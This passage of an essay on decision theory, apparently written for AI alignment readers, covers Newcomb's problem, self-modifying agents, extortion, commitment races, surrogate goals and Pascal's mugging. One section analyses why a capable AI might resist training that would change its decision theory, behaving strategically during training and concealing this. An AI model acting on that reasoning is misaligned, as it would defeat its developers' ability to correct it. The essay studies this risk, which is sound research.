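Even on the evidential theorists' own terms, the argument may not favour their theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that EDT's success does not generalise. Suppose both boxes are transparent, so that you see whether the million is there before you choose. Your choice then gives you no further evidence about it, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. An accurate predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. Both agents tend to leave with $1,000, while somebody who would take one box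 even after seeing the million tends to get the million, so the same argument can be made against both theories.

Neal defends CDT by considering how a predictor could work. A realistic one would use statistical patterns in people's histories and examinations, and would be right often enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal argues that common sense favours taking both in this case. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, where having a mind depends on how a system works, the simulated person is conscious too, and you could not tell whether you were the simulation. If you were, your choice would cause the box to be filled or left empty, so CDT also recommends taking one box. For example, if you have even odds of being the simulation and care about what the real participant receives, taking one box gains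 an expected $500,000 and gives up an expected $500. If this is right, CDT and EDT agents would act alike when the predictor is near-perfect but still disagree when it relies on statistical patterns.

### Testing decision theories like medicines

Greene thinks decision theorists should work more like pharmacologists, who vary a treatment and measure its effects. The experiments are imaginary, but theorists must still choose what to vary. In Newcomb's problem, if we vary the act and hold fixed everything it can't affect, two-boxing earns $1,000 more, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If we vary the decision theory a person uses, starting before the prediction, the prediction changes too, and people whose theory recommends one-boxing do better in both versions. Greene favours the second kind of test, and calls theories designed to do well in it "success-first".

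A fair test of decision theories gives the agents accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power, and it rewards or punishes them only for their choices, not for the theory they follow. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, their deaths would not be evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu medicine would not show that the medicine is bad. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Greene therefore rejects the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality.

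Finding a theory that wins is harder. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to its earlier plans, but it takes both boxes if nobody warned it about the prediction in time to make one. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory needs no warning, because the agent follows the strategy it would have chosen from its initial beliefs. On a causal reading, however, the agent's choice depends, oddly, on how probable it would have thought it, before having any evidence, that the date is earlier than the prediction. If the prediction takes place at noon on 1 July 2017, the agent takes both boxes when its probability for an earlier date is below about one in a thousand. Greene mentions functional decision theory (FDT) as a possible solution but leaves its assessment open.

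Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. If so, capable agents could all accept this method and still choose different theories because they expect to face different problems.

### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case called Adversarial Offer, in which a causal decision theorist pays to lose money when it could have walked away. This is harder to explain away than Newcomb's problem, where a causal decision theorist can say that the million was never available.

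A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. If she expected him to buy one box, the other has money in it, and if she expected him to buy neither, both do. The buyer therefore knows that at least one box contains $3. His probabilities for the two boxes must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. By CDT's calculation that box is worth at least

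0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50,

and he buys it. But the box he buys contains money only when the seller is wrong, so his average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An EDT agent buys nothing. Once the CDT buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller's estimate, because he then treats his purchase as evidence.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, and he knows he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He is now certain to be $0.20 poorer, although he would have lost nothing by refusing on both days.

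This is a Dutch book, the kind of trap a bookmaker can set for an agent with inconsistent probabilities. *Dutch-Booking CDT* sketches a more general version for decisions in which an act's causal and evidential expected values differ. The agent bets on the outcome as it acts, using the causal value, and then immediately bets again using the evidential value. In a related case, *Frustration and Delay* describes a CDT agent that turns down a free $1,000, foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer, and gains nothing in return.

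The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent then expects to gain at least $0.05 from the better-looking box, while buyers lose about $0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds against people. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

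One proposal is that the buyer toss a coin to decide, but CDT never strictly prefers this, and a seller who can see the coin could empty both boxes whenever the buyer uses it. Another is to choose only "ratifiable" options, those that still look best once you know you will take them. Without a coin, none of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will buy neither, both look full, so buying one looks better.

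Two modifications do better. The buyer could act on Tuesday according to the plan that looked best on Monday. This saves the $0.20, but he still loses money if he has no earlier day on which to plan. Alternatively, he could hold a range of probabilities about the boxes instead of a single one, and judge each option by its worst case. He would then decline both of the seller's boxes, since either might be the empty one, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent can therefore avoid the seller's trap without becoming a one-boxer.

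Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT, denies that it recommends the purchase. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he requires that a choice maximise expected utility by the agent's beliefs at the time of choosing, when it knows what it is about to do. Buying a box fails that requirement, so the rational buyer stays undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average, more than an EDT agent makes. If the seller can foresee it, no option is stable, and Schwarz allows that there may then be no rational choice.

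A case by J. Dmitri Gallow troubles Schwarz more. The agent picks one of three boxes arranged in a cycle and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end with, $100 in the next box and −$100 in the previous one. Whatever the agent expects to do, the next box looks $100 better, so a CDT agent swaps. Against a perfect predictor it always loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz answers that the set-up favours EDT agents, as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor leaves $0 in the box an EDT agent first takes and −$100 in the one a CDT agent first takes.

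These cases are a serious problem for a CDT agent that uses its beliefs from before deliberation and can't hide its choices. They give it a reason to change decision theories, but EDT, FDT and the worst-case version of CDT would all protect it from the seller.

### "Winning isn't enough"

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that no broader measure of performance is enough by itself to choose among the remaining theories. They consider four things that "performing well" might mean.

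Capability might mean never following a strategy that is certain to do worse than an available alternative. This requirement rules out little, because an agent can meet it with almost any prior. The agent does not even need precise probabilities. It can use a range of them, exclude any plan that another plan beats under every probability in the range, and pick from the rest.

Being capable might mean doing well in the long run. Some learning methods provably approach the best available strategy if they can keep trying strategies and observing the results. But agents often can't observe the results they care about, and after some mistakes they can't try again. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of endless trials, which no agent reaches.

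Past success is a third candidate, but it matters only if its causes still apply. For example, gut feelings may be a good guide to a stranger's character but a bad guide to the stock market. To tell whether the causes of its success still apply, an agent needs beliefs about what they are, and justifying those beliefs by past success would be circular.

The remaining candidate is agreement with intuitions about particular cases. Someone might reject a theory because it recommends an act that seems plainly foolish. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that this judges the theory by the acts it recommends, when it was supposed to be judged by the consequences.

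The circularity is especially clear for decision theories. Comparing what CDT and EDT would earn requires asking what would happen if the agent adopted each one, and the two theories differ on how to evaluate that "if". Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that agents also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. People may find different principles compelling, as they do in ethics.

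Readers of the essay raised several objections, including that it attacks a view hardly anyone holds, namely that avoiding certain losses is enough to settle what to do. That is a fair complaint about the essay's target, but the argument still applies to anyone who expects performance to pick out a single decision theory.

A more substantial objection defends "winning" as a guide to which outcomes are possible. A payoff table for Newcomb's problem includes the outcome in which a perfect predictor expects one-boxing and the agent takes both boxes. That outcome can never occur, so a decision rule should not give it weight. When the boxes are transparent, how an agent would respond to a full box helps determine whether it ever sees one. This is a good reason to distrust the payoff table. A causal theorist will answer that the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so the objection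 persuades only people who already treat their choice as settling what the predictor did.

Other readers questioned how much freedom imprecise probabilities leave. Suppose you have no idea whether donating $1,000 to some cause does good on balance, and a new report will give you one more consideration for or against it. A plan to donate only if the report is favourable can beat a plan that ignores the report, even though you would still be unsure about the cause after reading it. You can therefore sometimes compare plans even when you cannot compare the single acts. The reply was that this ranks plans only for someone who is going to read the report anyway. It does not show that reading the report is better than doing something else, the reply continued, because research has its own side effects.

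An agent that recalculates its permissible plans at every step using only its current beliefs can also make a sequence of choices that is certain to leave it worse off. The essay's defenders accept this and propose excluding plans that were already inferior from some fixed earlier standpoint. An agent that follows this rule resembles an updateless one in that respect.

### An agent that rewrites itself at noon

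Even without an agreed ranking of decision theories, agents might converge if each improves itself by its own standards. CDT seems a likely case, since it often recommends its own replacement. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that you should bind yourself to one-boxing before the prediction if you can. Binding yourself at that point causes the predictor to fill the box.

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its decision rule at noon. One predictor scanned it at 11 o'clock and has already set up her boxes, and another will scan it at 1 o'clock. Both are 99% accurate, each has her own pair of boxes with the usual Newcomb payoffs, and the agent will choose from both pairs at 3 o'clock. Let q be the agent's probability that the 11 o'clock predictor filled her opaque box. At noon the agent calculates the total value of three possible successors.

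| Successor | Against the 11 o'clock scan | Against the 1 o'clock scan | Value by CDT's calculation at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CDT | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | q × $1,000,000 + $12,000 |
| Always one-boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box | q × $1,000,000 + $990,000 |
| One-boxes only against later scans | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | q × $1,000,000 + $991,000 |

The successor that treats the two scans differently does $1,000 better than the next best, whatever q is. Rewriting itself can affect the 1 o'clock prediction but not the 11 o'clock one, so the agent sees no reason to give up the extra $1,000 from the earlier predictor. That predictor will usually have foreseen this and left her box empty, so the rewritten agent collects about $1,001,000 on average.

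An agent that began with EDT treats its decision at noon as evidence about both predictions. As long as it hasn't looked inside the boxes, it plans to one-box against both scans and collects $1,980,000 on average. Both agents reviewed their decision rules without making a mistake, but they act differently towards the 11 o'clock predictor because they started with different theories.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, derive the same pattern in general. A CDT agent at time t would switch to whatever rule looks best by its causal reasoning at t. The resulting agent does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t but badly in those that began before it. A CDT agent that will soon be copied and then face its copy in the twin prisoner's dilemma would rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying. If it misses that chance and each copy gets another one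 afterwards, both refuse the improvement, since each regards the other's decision as independent of its own. The agent's goals are the same throughout, and greater intelligence would help it carry out the calculation that leads it to refuse.

Whether the rewritten agent one-boxes depends on whether the rewrite could causally influence the prediction, not on when the prediction is made. If somebody saved a copy of the agent at 11 and used only that copy to make a prediction at 5 o'clock, the rewritten agent would still two-box against them. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone with the agent's original source code can create such a situation, which affects how the agent responds to threats.

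EDT is not stable either. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before it sees inside a pair of transparent boxes, but would take both boxes once it had looked. Like the CDT agent, it would rewrite its decision rule if it could. Its new rule would make an exception for what it already knew at the time of the rewrite, whereas the CDT agent's new rule makes an exception for what it could no longer influence.

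Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, and they criticize CDT for failing to do so. This has some force as a test of a theory, but it is a weaker reason to expect convergence, because more than one rule can pass. The successor that distinguishes between early and late scans has no further reason to change, and an agent that began with FDT has no reason to become that successor. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that FDT appeared to avoid all known weaknesses of CDT and EDT. Even if that is true, an agent using CDT to decide whether to switch would not adopt FDT in full.

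Some critics doubt that the difference would matter much in practice. The agent might conceal its history, so that others could not tell it had ever followed CDT. It might also become powerful enough early on that no rival with an old scan could threaten it. Either possibility could make the lingering difference harmless, but the agents would still follow different rules.

### Reasons to protect a decision theory from change

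An AI system may rewrite itself, but developers also change it through training, and a capable system might resist. This worry is usually about goals. Everitt and colleagues give three conditions under which an agent will protect its goals: it judges possible futures by its current goals, it can predict how a modification would change its behaviour, and the goals themselves don't favour being modified.

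A 2025 argument applies the same reasoning to decision theories. Suppose an AI system has an initial decision theory and a goal that extends beyond its current training. It knows that training will change the theory, and it judges by its current theory that the new one would serve its goal less well. It then has a reason to resist training, or to behave during training in a way that avoids the change. This could happen even if the developers did not want to change its goals.

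The parallel is not exact, because agents often approve of some changes to their decision theory but rarely approve of replacing a goal such as making paperclips. In the noon example, an EDT agent that developers planned to convert to CDT would resist, because it would expect to earn $22,000 instead of $1,980,000. A CDT agent that had to choose between staying as it was and always one-boxing would accept the change, which it values at $978,000. It would object only if it could have the mixed rule instead, or if all its predictors had already scanned it, in which case one-boxing would cost it $1,000 each time.

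Resistance of this kind also takes more sophisticated reasoning than protecting a goal, so it would probably appear later in training, if at all. By then the system might be better at concealing it. The argument shows that some agents would have a motive to resist, but not how often training produces agents with the necessary foresight and long-term goals.

If a system does have a motive to keep its decision theory, the theory it holds early on matters more. For example, developers who reward cooperation between copies of a model might expect to produce an agent that reasons like an evidential decision theorist. They might instead get one that cooperates during training to keep its earlier theory.

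### Whether decision theories are more like values or beliefs

AI safety researchers have debated on discussion forums whether capable agents would settle on one decision theory. Some hold that decision theory is more like values than empirical beliefs, and that there is no reason to expect sufficiently intelligent beings to agree on one. Their main evidence is that agents following causal decision theory (CDT) rewrite themselves into different kinds of agents than those following evidential decision theory (EDT). They tend to view the choice of a universal prior the same way.

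Others find this very hard to believe, because they are confident that greater intelligence reliably leads an agent to cooperate with copies of itself. They concede that convergence would be incomplete, but beliefs don't fully converge either, since an agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability never comes to accept it. Decision theories might likewise converge within a few large classes, and perhaps nearly all real minds would fall into one of them. They add that even values depend on reasoning more than the comparison suggests, because people have to reason at length to find out what they value, and how they reason affects what they conclude.

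The noon example supports part of each position. CDT and EDT agents that can rewrite themselves come to agree about opaque boxes filled after a later scan, and a CDT agent would arrange in advance to cooperate with copies made afterwards. They converge a lot, whereas an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks do not converge in any comparable way. But the agreement does not extend to predictions the CDT agent can no longer influence, such as those of a copy that already exists.

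More evidence might not resolve the remaining disagreement, since one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about everything they will observe. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better.

An agent might still change its theory because a philosophical argument convinced it, without first checking whether its current theory recommended the change. People sometimes move from two-boxing to one-boxing in this way. A machine with much greater philosophical skill might find an argument that settles which theory is right, and then capability would lead to convergence. Sceptics reply that nobody knows of a procedure that reliably answers philosophical questions correctly, so nobody knows how to build a system that follows one. A system could also reason its way to a mistaken theory and then resist revising it.

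## Formal arguments: responses to extortion

An agent's way of deciding matters most when someone who wants something from the agent can predict its choices. The predictor in Newcomb's problem uses this ability to give out money, but the same ability would help a blackmailer choose victims. Agents that are equally good at predicting and planning may respond to the same threat in opposite ways.

Extortion is a demand backed by a threat that the threatener would rather not carry out. A man who asks a shopkeeper for money in return for leaving her windows alone would rather be paid than spend the night breaking glass. In 1984 Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. If I say that I will do something unless you comply, I am warning you if doing it would be worse for you but not for me, and threatening you if it would be worse for both of us. A neighbour who says she will put up a fence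 unless you control your dog is giving a warning, as long as she would be happy with the fence.

Bargaining is harder to tell apart from extortion. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. Refusing to accept less than $80 seems close to blackmail, while holding out for $50 seems reasonable. Nobody would call a barista a blackmailer for keeping a latte until the customer pays $3.95. Parfit's test also doesn't count this as extortion, because the barista would rather keep the coffee than give it away. But the test doesn't distinguish holding out for $80 from holding out for $50, because walking away leaves the agent worse off in both cases.

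Another test for extortion is whether the victim ends up worse off than if the two had never met. By this test, the window-breaker is extorting but the agent demanding $80 is not, since without a partner there would have been no $100 to split. An agent built to refuse extortion would need some test of this kind, and agents with different tests would refuse different demands.

### When refusing is the better policy

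Suppose a threatener demands 40 from an agent and threatens to do 60 worth of harm if it refuses. The threatener would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. Once the agent has received a believable threat, it would lose 40 by paying and 60 by refusing, so an agent that decides case by case pays. Agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) reason this way.

Now suppose everyone expects the agent to refuse. A threatener who follows through would lose 5 and gain nothing, so anyone who takes the agent's policy into account won't threaten it. The agent can deter threats even if it sometimes pays. If it pays with probability p, the threatener gains 40p and loses 5(1 − p) on average, so a threat is worthwhile only if p is above 1/9.

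Some threateners will act regardless of the agent's policy. They may have misjudged the agent, may have bound themselves in advance, or may want a reputation for ruthlessness. Let q be their share of all potential threateners, and suppose every potential threatener would threaten an agent that pays. The agent then loses an average of 40 per potential threatener if it always pays and 60q if it always refuses.

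| Share who threaten regardless (q) | Loss if the agent always pays | Loss if the agent always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 |
| 50% | 40 | 30 |
| 67% | 40 | 40 |
| 90% | 40 | 54 |

Refusing is better only when q is less than the demand divided by the threatened harm, which is two thirds here. A small demand backed by a severe threat is therefore the hardest to refuse.

Whether an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) gives in to blackmail can depend on how accurately the blackmailer predicts its response. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if published. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision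 theory pay once the program is running. An FDT agent treats its choice as also affecting what the blackmailer predicted, so it compares a certain loss of $1,000 with a small chance of losing $1,000,000. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average. The agent therefore refuses, even after it receives the blackmail letter and knows that she predicted wrongly this time. If her error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

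It is debatable whether refusing a threat is rational when you know it will be carried out. Parfit imagined being enslaved on an island by a man with a bomb, who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. You can free yourself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. One day the man forgets that you have changed and threatens to blow up the island unless you hand him a coconut. You refuse, and both of you die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. Schwarz similarly does not accept that a way of choosing is rational just because agents who choose that way fare better. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is rational to act on a disposition that it is rational to acquire, both here and in Newcomb's problem.

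Agents that agree about the theory may still disagree about q. An agent that thinks half of all threateners would act regardless should refuse in the game above, and one that thinks 80% would do so should pay. Evidence could bring their estimates together, but an agent that always pays, like the AIXI agent that never pulled the right-hand lever, learns little from its own experience, since both kinds of threatener treat it the same way. To learn more, it would have to watch what happens to agents that refuse.

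The CDT agent that rewrites itself at noon also remains partly vulnerable to extortion. It would refuse blackmailers who study it after noon but still pay those who rely on an earlier scan.

### XOR blackmail

Agents can also lose money to a letter that threatens nothing. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system that trades shares and has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in. If there is a scandal, the system will lose $150 million. An honest researcher with a copy of the system's source code can predict its choices perfectly, and she finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of these statements is true:

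- There is no scandal, and the system will pay when it gets the message.
- There is a scandal, and the system will not pay when it gets the message.

The message explains the whole procedure but doesn't reveal which statement is true. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the same story about a house that may have termites, and call it XOR blackmail, where XOR means "one or the other but not both". Soares and Fallenstein give the scandal a probability of 0.4%. The following comparison of the two policies uses a rounder 1%.

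| Policy | No scandal (99%) | Scandal (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the message comes | Message comes, system loses $100 million | No message, system loses $150 million | $100.5 million |
| Refuse if the message comes | No message, system loses nothing | Message comes, system loses $150 million | $1.5 million |

Paying never prevents a scandal. It only makes the system someone worth writing to, at an average cost of $99 million.

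An EDT agent that has received the message pays because, given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A CDT agent refuses because the scandal has either happened or not, and paying would cost another $100 million in either case. An FDT agent also refuses, but it disagrees with the CDT agent about what would have happened if it had paid. The CDT agent holds that the message would still have come and the perfect predictor would have been wrong, while the FDT agent holds that the message would never have come.

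Defenders of EDT usually answer cases like the smoking lesion by saying that an agent who already knows its own urges learns nothing more from its act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this reply doesn't help in XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays. XOR blackmail is also a cleaner test of EDT than Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the old charge that EDT recommends irrationally managing the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem demonstrates it, because FDT and some other theories give the same answer as EDT there. In XOR blackmail, FDT agrees with CDT instead.

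An EDT agent that hears about the scheme before any message arrives will try to escape it by binding itself to refuse or by blocking the researcher's messages. At that point, it too prefers losing $1.5 million on average to losing $100.5 million. EDT is therefore unstable here, as it was with the transparent boxes.

It is doubtful that XOR blackmail is really blackmail, because the researcher neither causes the scandal nor offers to stop it, and she harms nobody who ignores her. Yudkowsky objects to the name for this reason in an entry titled *termite dilemma*, where the letter-writer states that he did not put the termites in the building. An agent's response to XOR blackmail therefore shows how it treats its own acts as evidence, but we can infer little from it about how the agent would respond to a bomb threat.

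### Commitment races

In the game with demands of 40, suppose the agent can recognise threateners who will carry out their threat if refused. If the number of these threateners is fixed, the agent does best to pay them and refuse everyone else, which costs it 40q. But once others know that it pays such threateners, they have a reason to become threateners of this kind, for example by building a machine that automatically breaks the windows unless the money arrives. The agent would then have done better to commit to refusing before anyone built the machine.

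Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, traces commitment races to agents that look only at the future consequences of each choice and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they make threats whenever the victim might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats no matter who created the situation. In a game of Chicken against such an opponent, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. The order in which the agents learn about each other determines who is first, so, as Soto also argued, agents are tempted to commit before they have thought things through.

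Commitments meant only for protection can also conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, where the Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose two agents are splitting $100, and the first has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $33 and the second about $67, because the most they could have hoped for was $50 and $100. If the first agent demands its Nash share and the second its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to about $117, and each regards the other as a bully.

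Kokotajlo doesn't expect disaster by default and isn't certain the problem is big. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo replies that this may not hold for AI systems, because software can bind itself by altering its own code and may be able to prove this more easily, and because victims may be unable to retaliate against some AI systems. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. Advanced AI systems might build similar institutions, which would protect even those disposed to pay.

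Researchers who expect superintelligent agents to coordinate by default think that clever agents would refuse to reward whoever commits first. Under their proposed rule, an agent that is dividing $10 with another and thinks $5 each is fair would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other agent would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for $5, whether or not it had committed to its demand beforehand.

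The rule also limits the damage when agents disagree about what is fair. In the $100 example, if the second agent proposes to keep $67, the first agent accepts just under 75% of the time, so the second agent gains just under $50 on average. They lose the whole $100 in about a quarter of such encounters, which is expensive but much less harmful than a war.

Sceptics object that this rule of randomised refusal works only on opponents who adjust to it. An opponent may instead expect you to adjust, and commit to punishing anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from its own. Given its early beliefs, that commitment can look as good to the opponent as randomised refusal looks to you, given yours. Nobody can profit from threatening an agent that never yields, but others may still harm it, as the man with the bomb did on Parfit's island. The disagreement is partly about whether superintelligent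 agents would converge on one decision procedure. If they all used the same one, and knew it, they could coordinate without racing to commit first.

Refusing to look at the other side's commitments might help an agent resist extortion. A driver who wears a blindfold in Chicken gives the opponent no reason to throw out the steering wheel. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on a similar idea, that a superintelligence could avoid simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating.

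DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. That seems reasonable. Both sides give clever agents reasons to want coordination, but wanting it doesn't determine which standard of fairness they will coordinate on.

### Surrogate goals

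If an agent can't prevent some threats from being made, it may still be possible to make them harmless. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests giving the agent an extra goal that nobody otherwise cares about, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the agent wants to prevent the sphere as much as it wants to prevent death, a threatener can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. The agent may still pay, but if it refuses and the threatener follows through, the threatener makes a harmless sphere instead of killing anyone.

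In the game above, a refusing agent loses 60q as measured by its original goals. With a surrogate goal that attracts every threat, that loss falls to zero. The agent must still respond to threats as if the harm were 60. If it refused more often because the sphere is harmless, the threatener would go back to the original threat.

For this to work, the threatener must believe that the agent cares about spheres, but an agent that has come to care about them has a reason to hide it. Threats against the surrogate must also be about as easy to carry out and as effective as the threats they replace. If they are less attractive, threateners may punish the change, and if they are more attractive, the agent will face more extortion. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the two kinds of threat are to the other. If the surrogate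 goal should apply only under threat, the agent must also distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which brings back the problem of the $80 demand.

Yudkowsky objected that a surrogate goal isn't reflectively stable. If the surrogate goal makes an agent truly hate platinum spheres, the agent will want to protect itself from threats to make them, so it may adopt a second surrogate goal or delete the first. Baumann replied that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goals. An updateless agent might not need to change its goals, since it could follow a policy of acting as though it cared about spheres.

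In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios containing an ordinary threat, such as a fraudulent company threatening to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. In a matching version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the first.

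Explaining the surrogate goal to the model in a prompt worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 further on suitable examples worked much better. So did using three separate prompts, in which the model first checked for a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version. The last prompt didn't mention the surrogate goal, so the model could not use the fact that the threat was harmless. Both methods had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. When money was at risk of burning for reasons unrelated to threats, the three-prompt method changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for further training.

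The models are several generations old, and their only choice was whether to give in. Their original responses to threats also partly reflected the instructions, because some models had never given in and others had given in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Even so, the experiment is evidence that developers can change what a system treats as a threat without noticeably changing its capabilities.

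### Changing goals to resist blackmail

Miller and colleagues propose a more direct defence, in which an agent changes its goals to penalise giving in. In the game above, a CDT agent loses 40 by paying and 60 by refusing. If it adds a penalty of 25 for paying a blackmailer, it would lose 65 by paying, so it refuses without any change to its decision theory. By its original goals, this is worth doing if the agent expects fewer than two thirds of threateners to act regardless. With this penalty, it would still pay a threatener who could inflict a loss of 80, so Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system giving itself an enormous penalty. But such a system would refuse even when the threat was real and the consequences were terrible.

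As with the machine that came to value keeping its promises, changing itself to resist blackmail helps an agent only if others can partly observe the change. An AI system much more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to make it. The agent also has to define blackmail in a way that still lets it buy a latte or pay an enemy to become an ally.

Miller and colleagues also describe a strategy that resembles a surrogate goal. A machine whose goal is to have more paperclips could modify itself to treat green ones as bad. Future enemies who want to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which would advance its original goal.

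Miller and colleagues expect intelligence to influence final goals because smarter agents understand these strategic advantages better. This would produce some convergence, since a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker that both face blackmail might both come to hate giving in to it. But their original goals would still be very different, and they would disagree about whether to turn steel into paperclips or thumbtacks.

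Full convergence needs much harsher conditions. Miller and colleagues describe a world in which many AI systems compete for resources they need to survive, have the same technology, and fail to agree on limits, and in which being slightly less competitive is fatal. Each system gains a little by giving more weight to goals that make others treat it well. Any system that holds back dies, so the survivors put almost all their weight on such goals. Even there, a former paperclip-maker would probably keep a small concern for paperclips, because it would have accepted only changes it expected to lead to more of them. The survivors would also be similar largely because every other kind of agent had been eliminated, and less because of what any one agent concluded as it became more capable.

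Competition can also preserve differences. Miller and colleagues give the example of agents, either aggressive or passive, that meet in pairs over a resource worth 40. Two passive agents share it, an aggressive agent takes everything from a passive one, and two aggressive agents fight and lose 60 each. If everyone else is passive, an aggressive agent gets 40 instead of 20, so aggression spreads. If everyone else is aggressive, a passive agent does better because it avoids the fight. The two types do equally well when a quarter of the agents are aggressive, with each type averaging 15 per meeting. A population in which every agent is aggressive a quarter of the time would also be in balance, so the theory predicts how much aggression there will be but not whether agents will differ. Two equally capable agents could therefore have different dispositions, one to make demands and the other to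 yield, and neither would gain by changing.

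## Formal arguments: tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

An agent may pay a threatener because it believes the threat. An agent that multiplies probabilities by payoffs may also pay when it is almost certain the threat is empty, if enough is at stake. A gamble whose appeal rests on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff is called a Pascalian bet, after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes religious belief a good wager.

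### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

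Most people would ignore the threat, but an agent with a universal prior, which favours hypotheses with short programs, can't dismiss it so easily. A very short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3. Describing the stranger's magic powers takes a much longer program, which makes the threat less probable, but its probability is still far above one in 3↑↑↑↑3. The number of threatened deaths therefore outweighs the low probability.

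The stranger might instead kill all those people because you paid, but this possibility cancels the original threat only if the two are almost exactly equally likely. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability determines whether paying has the higher expected value. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. He worried about an AI system that would calculate the answer and act on it.

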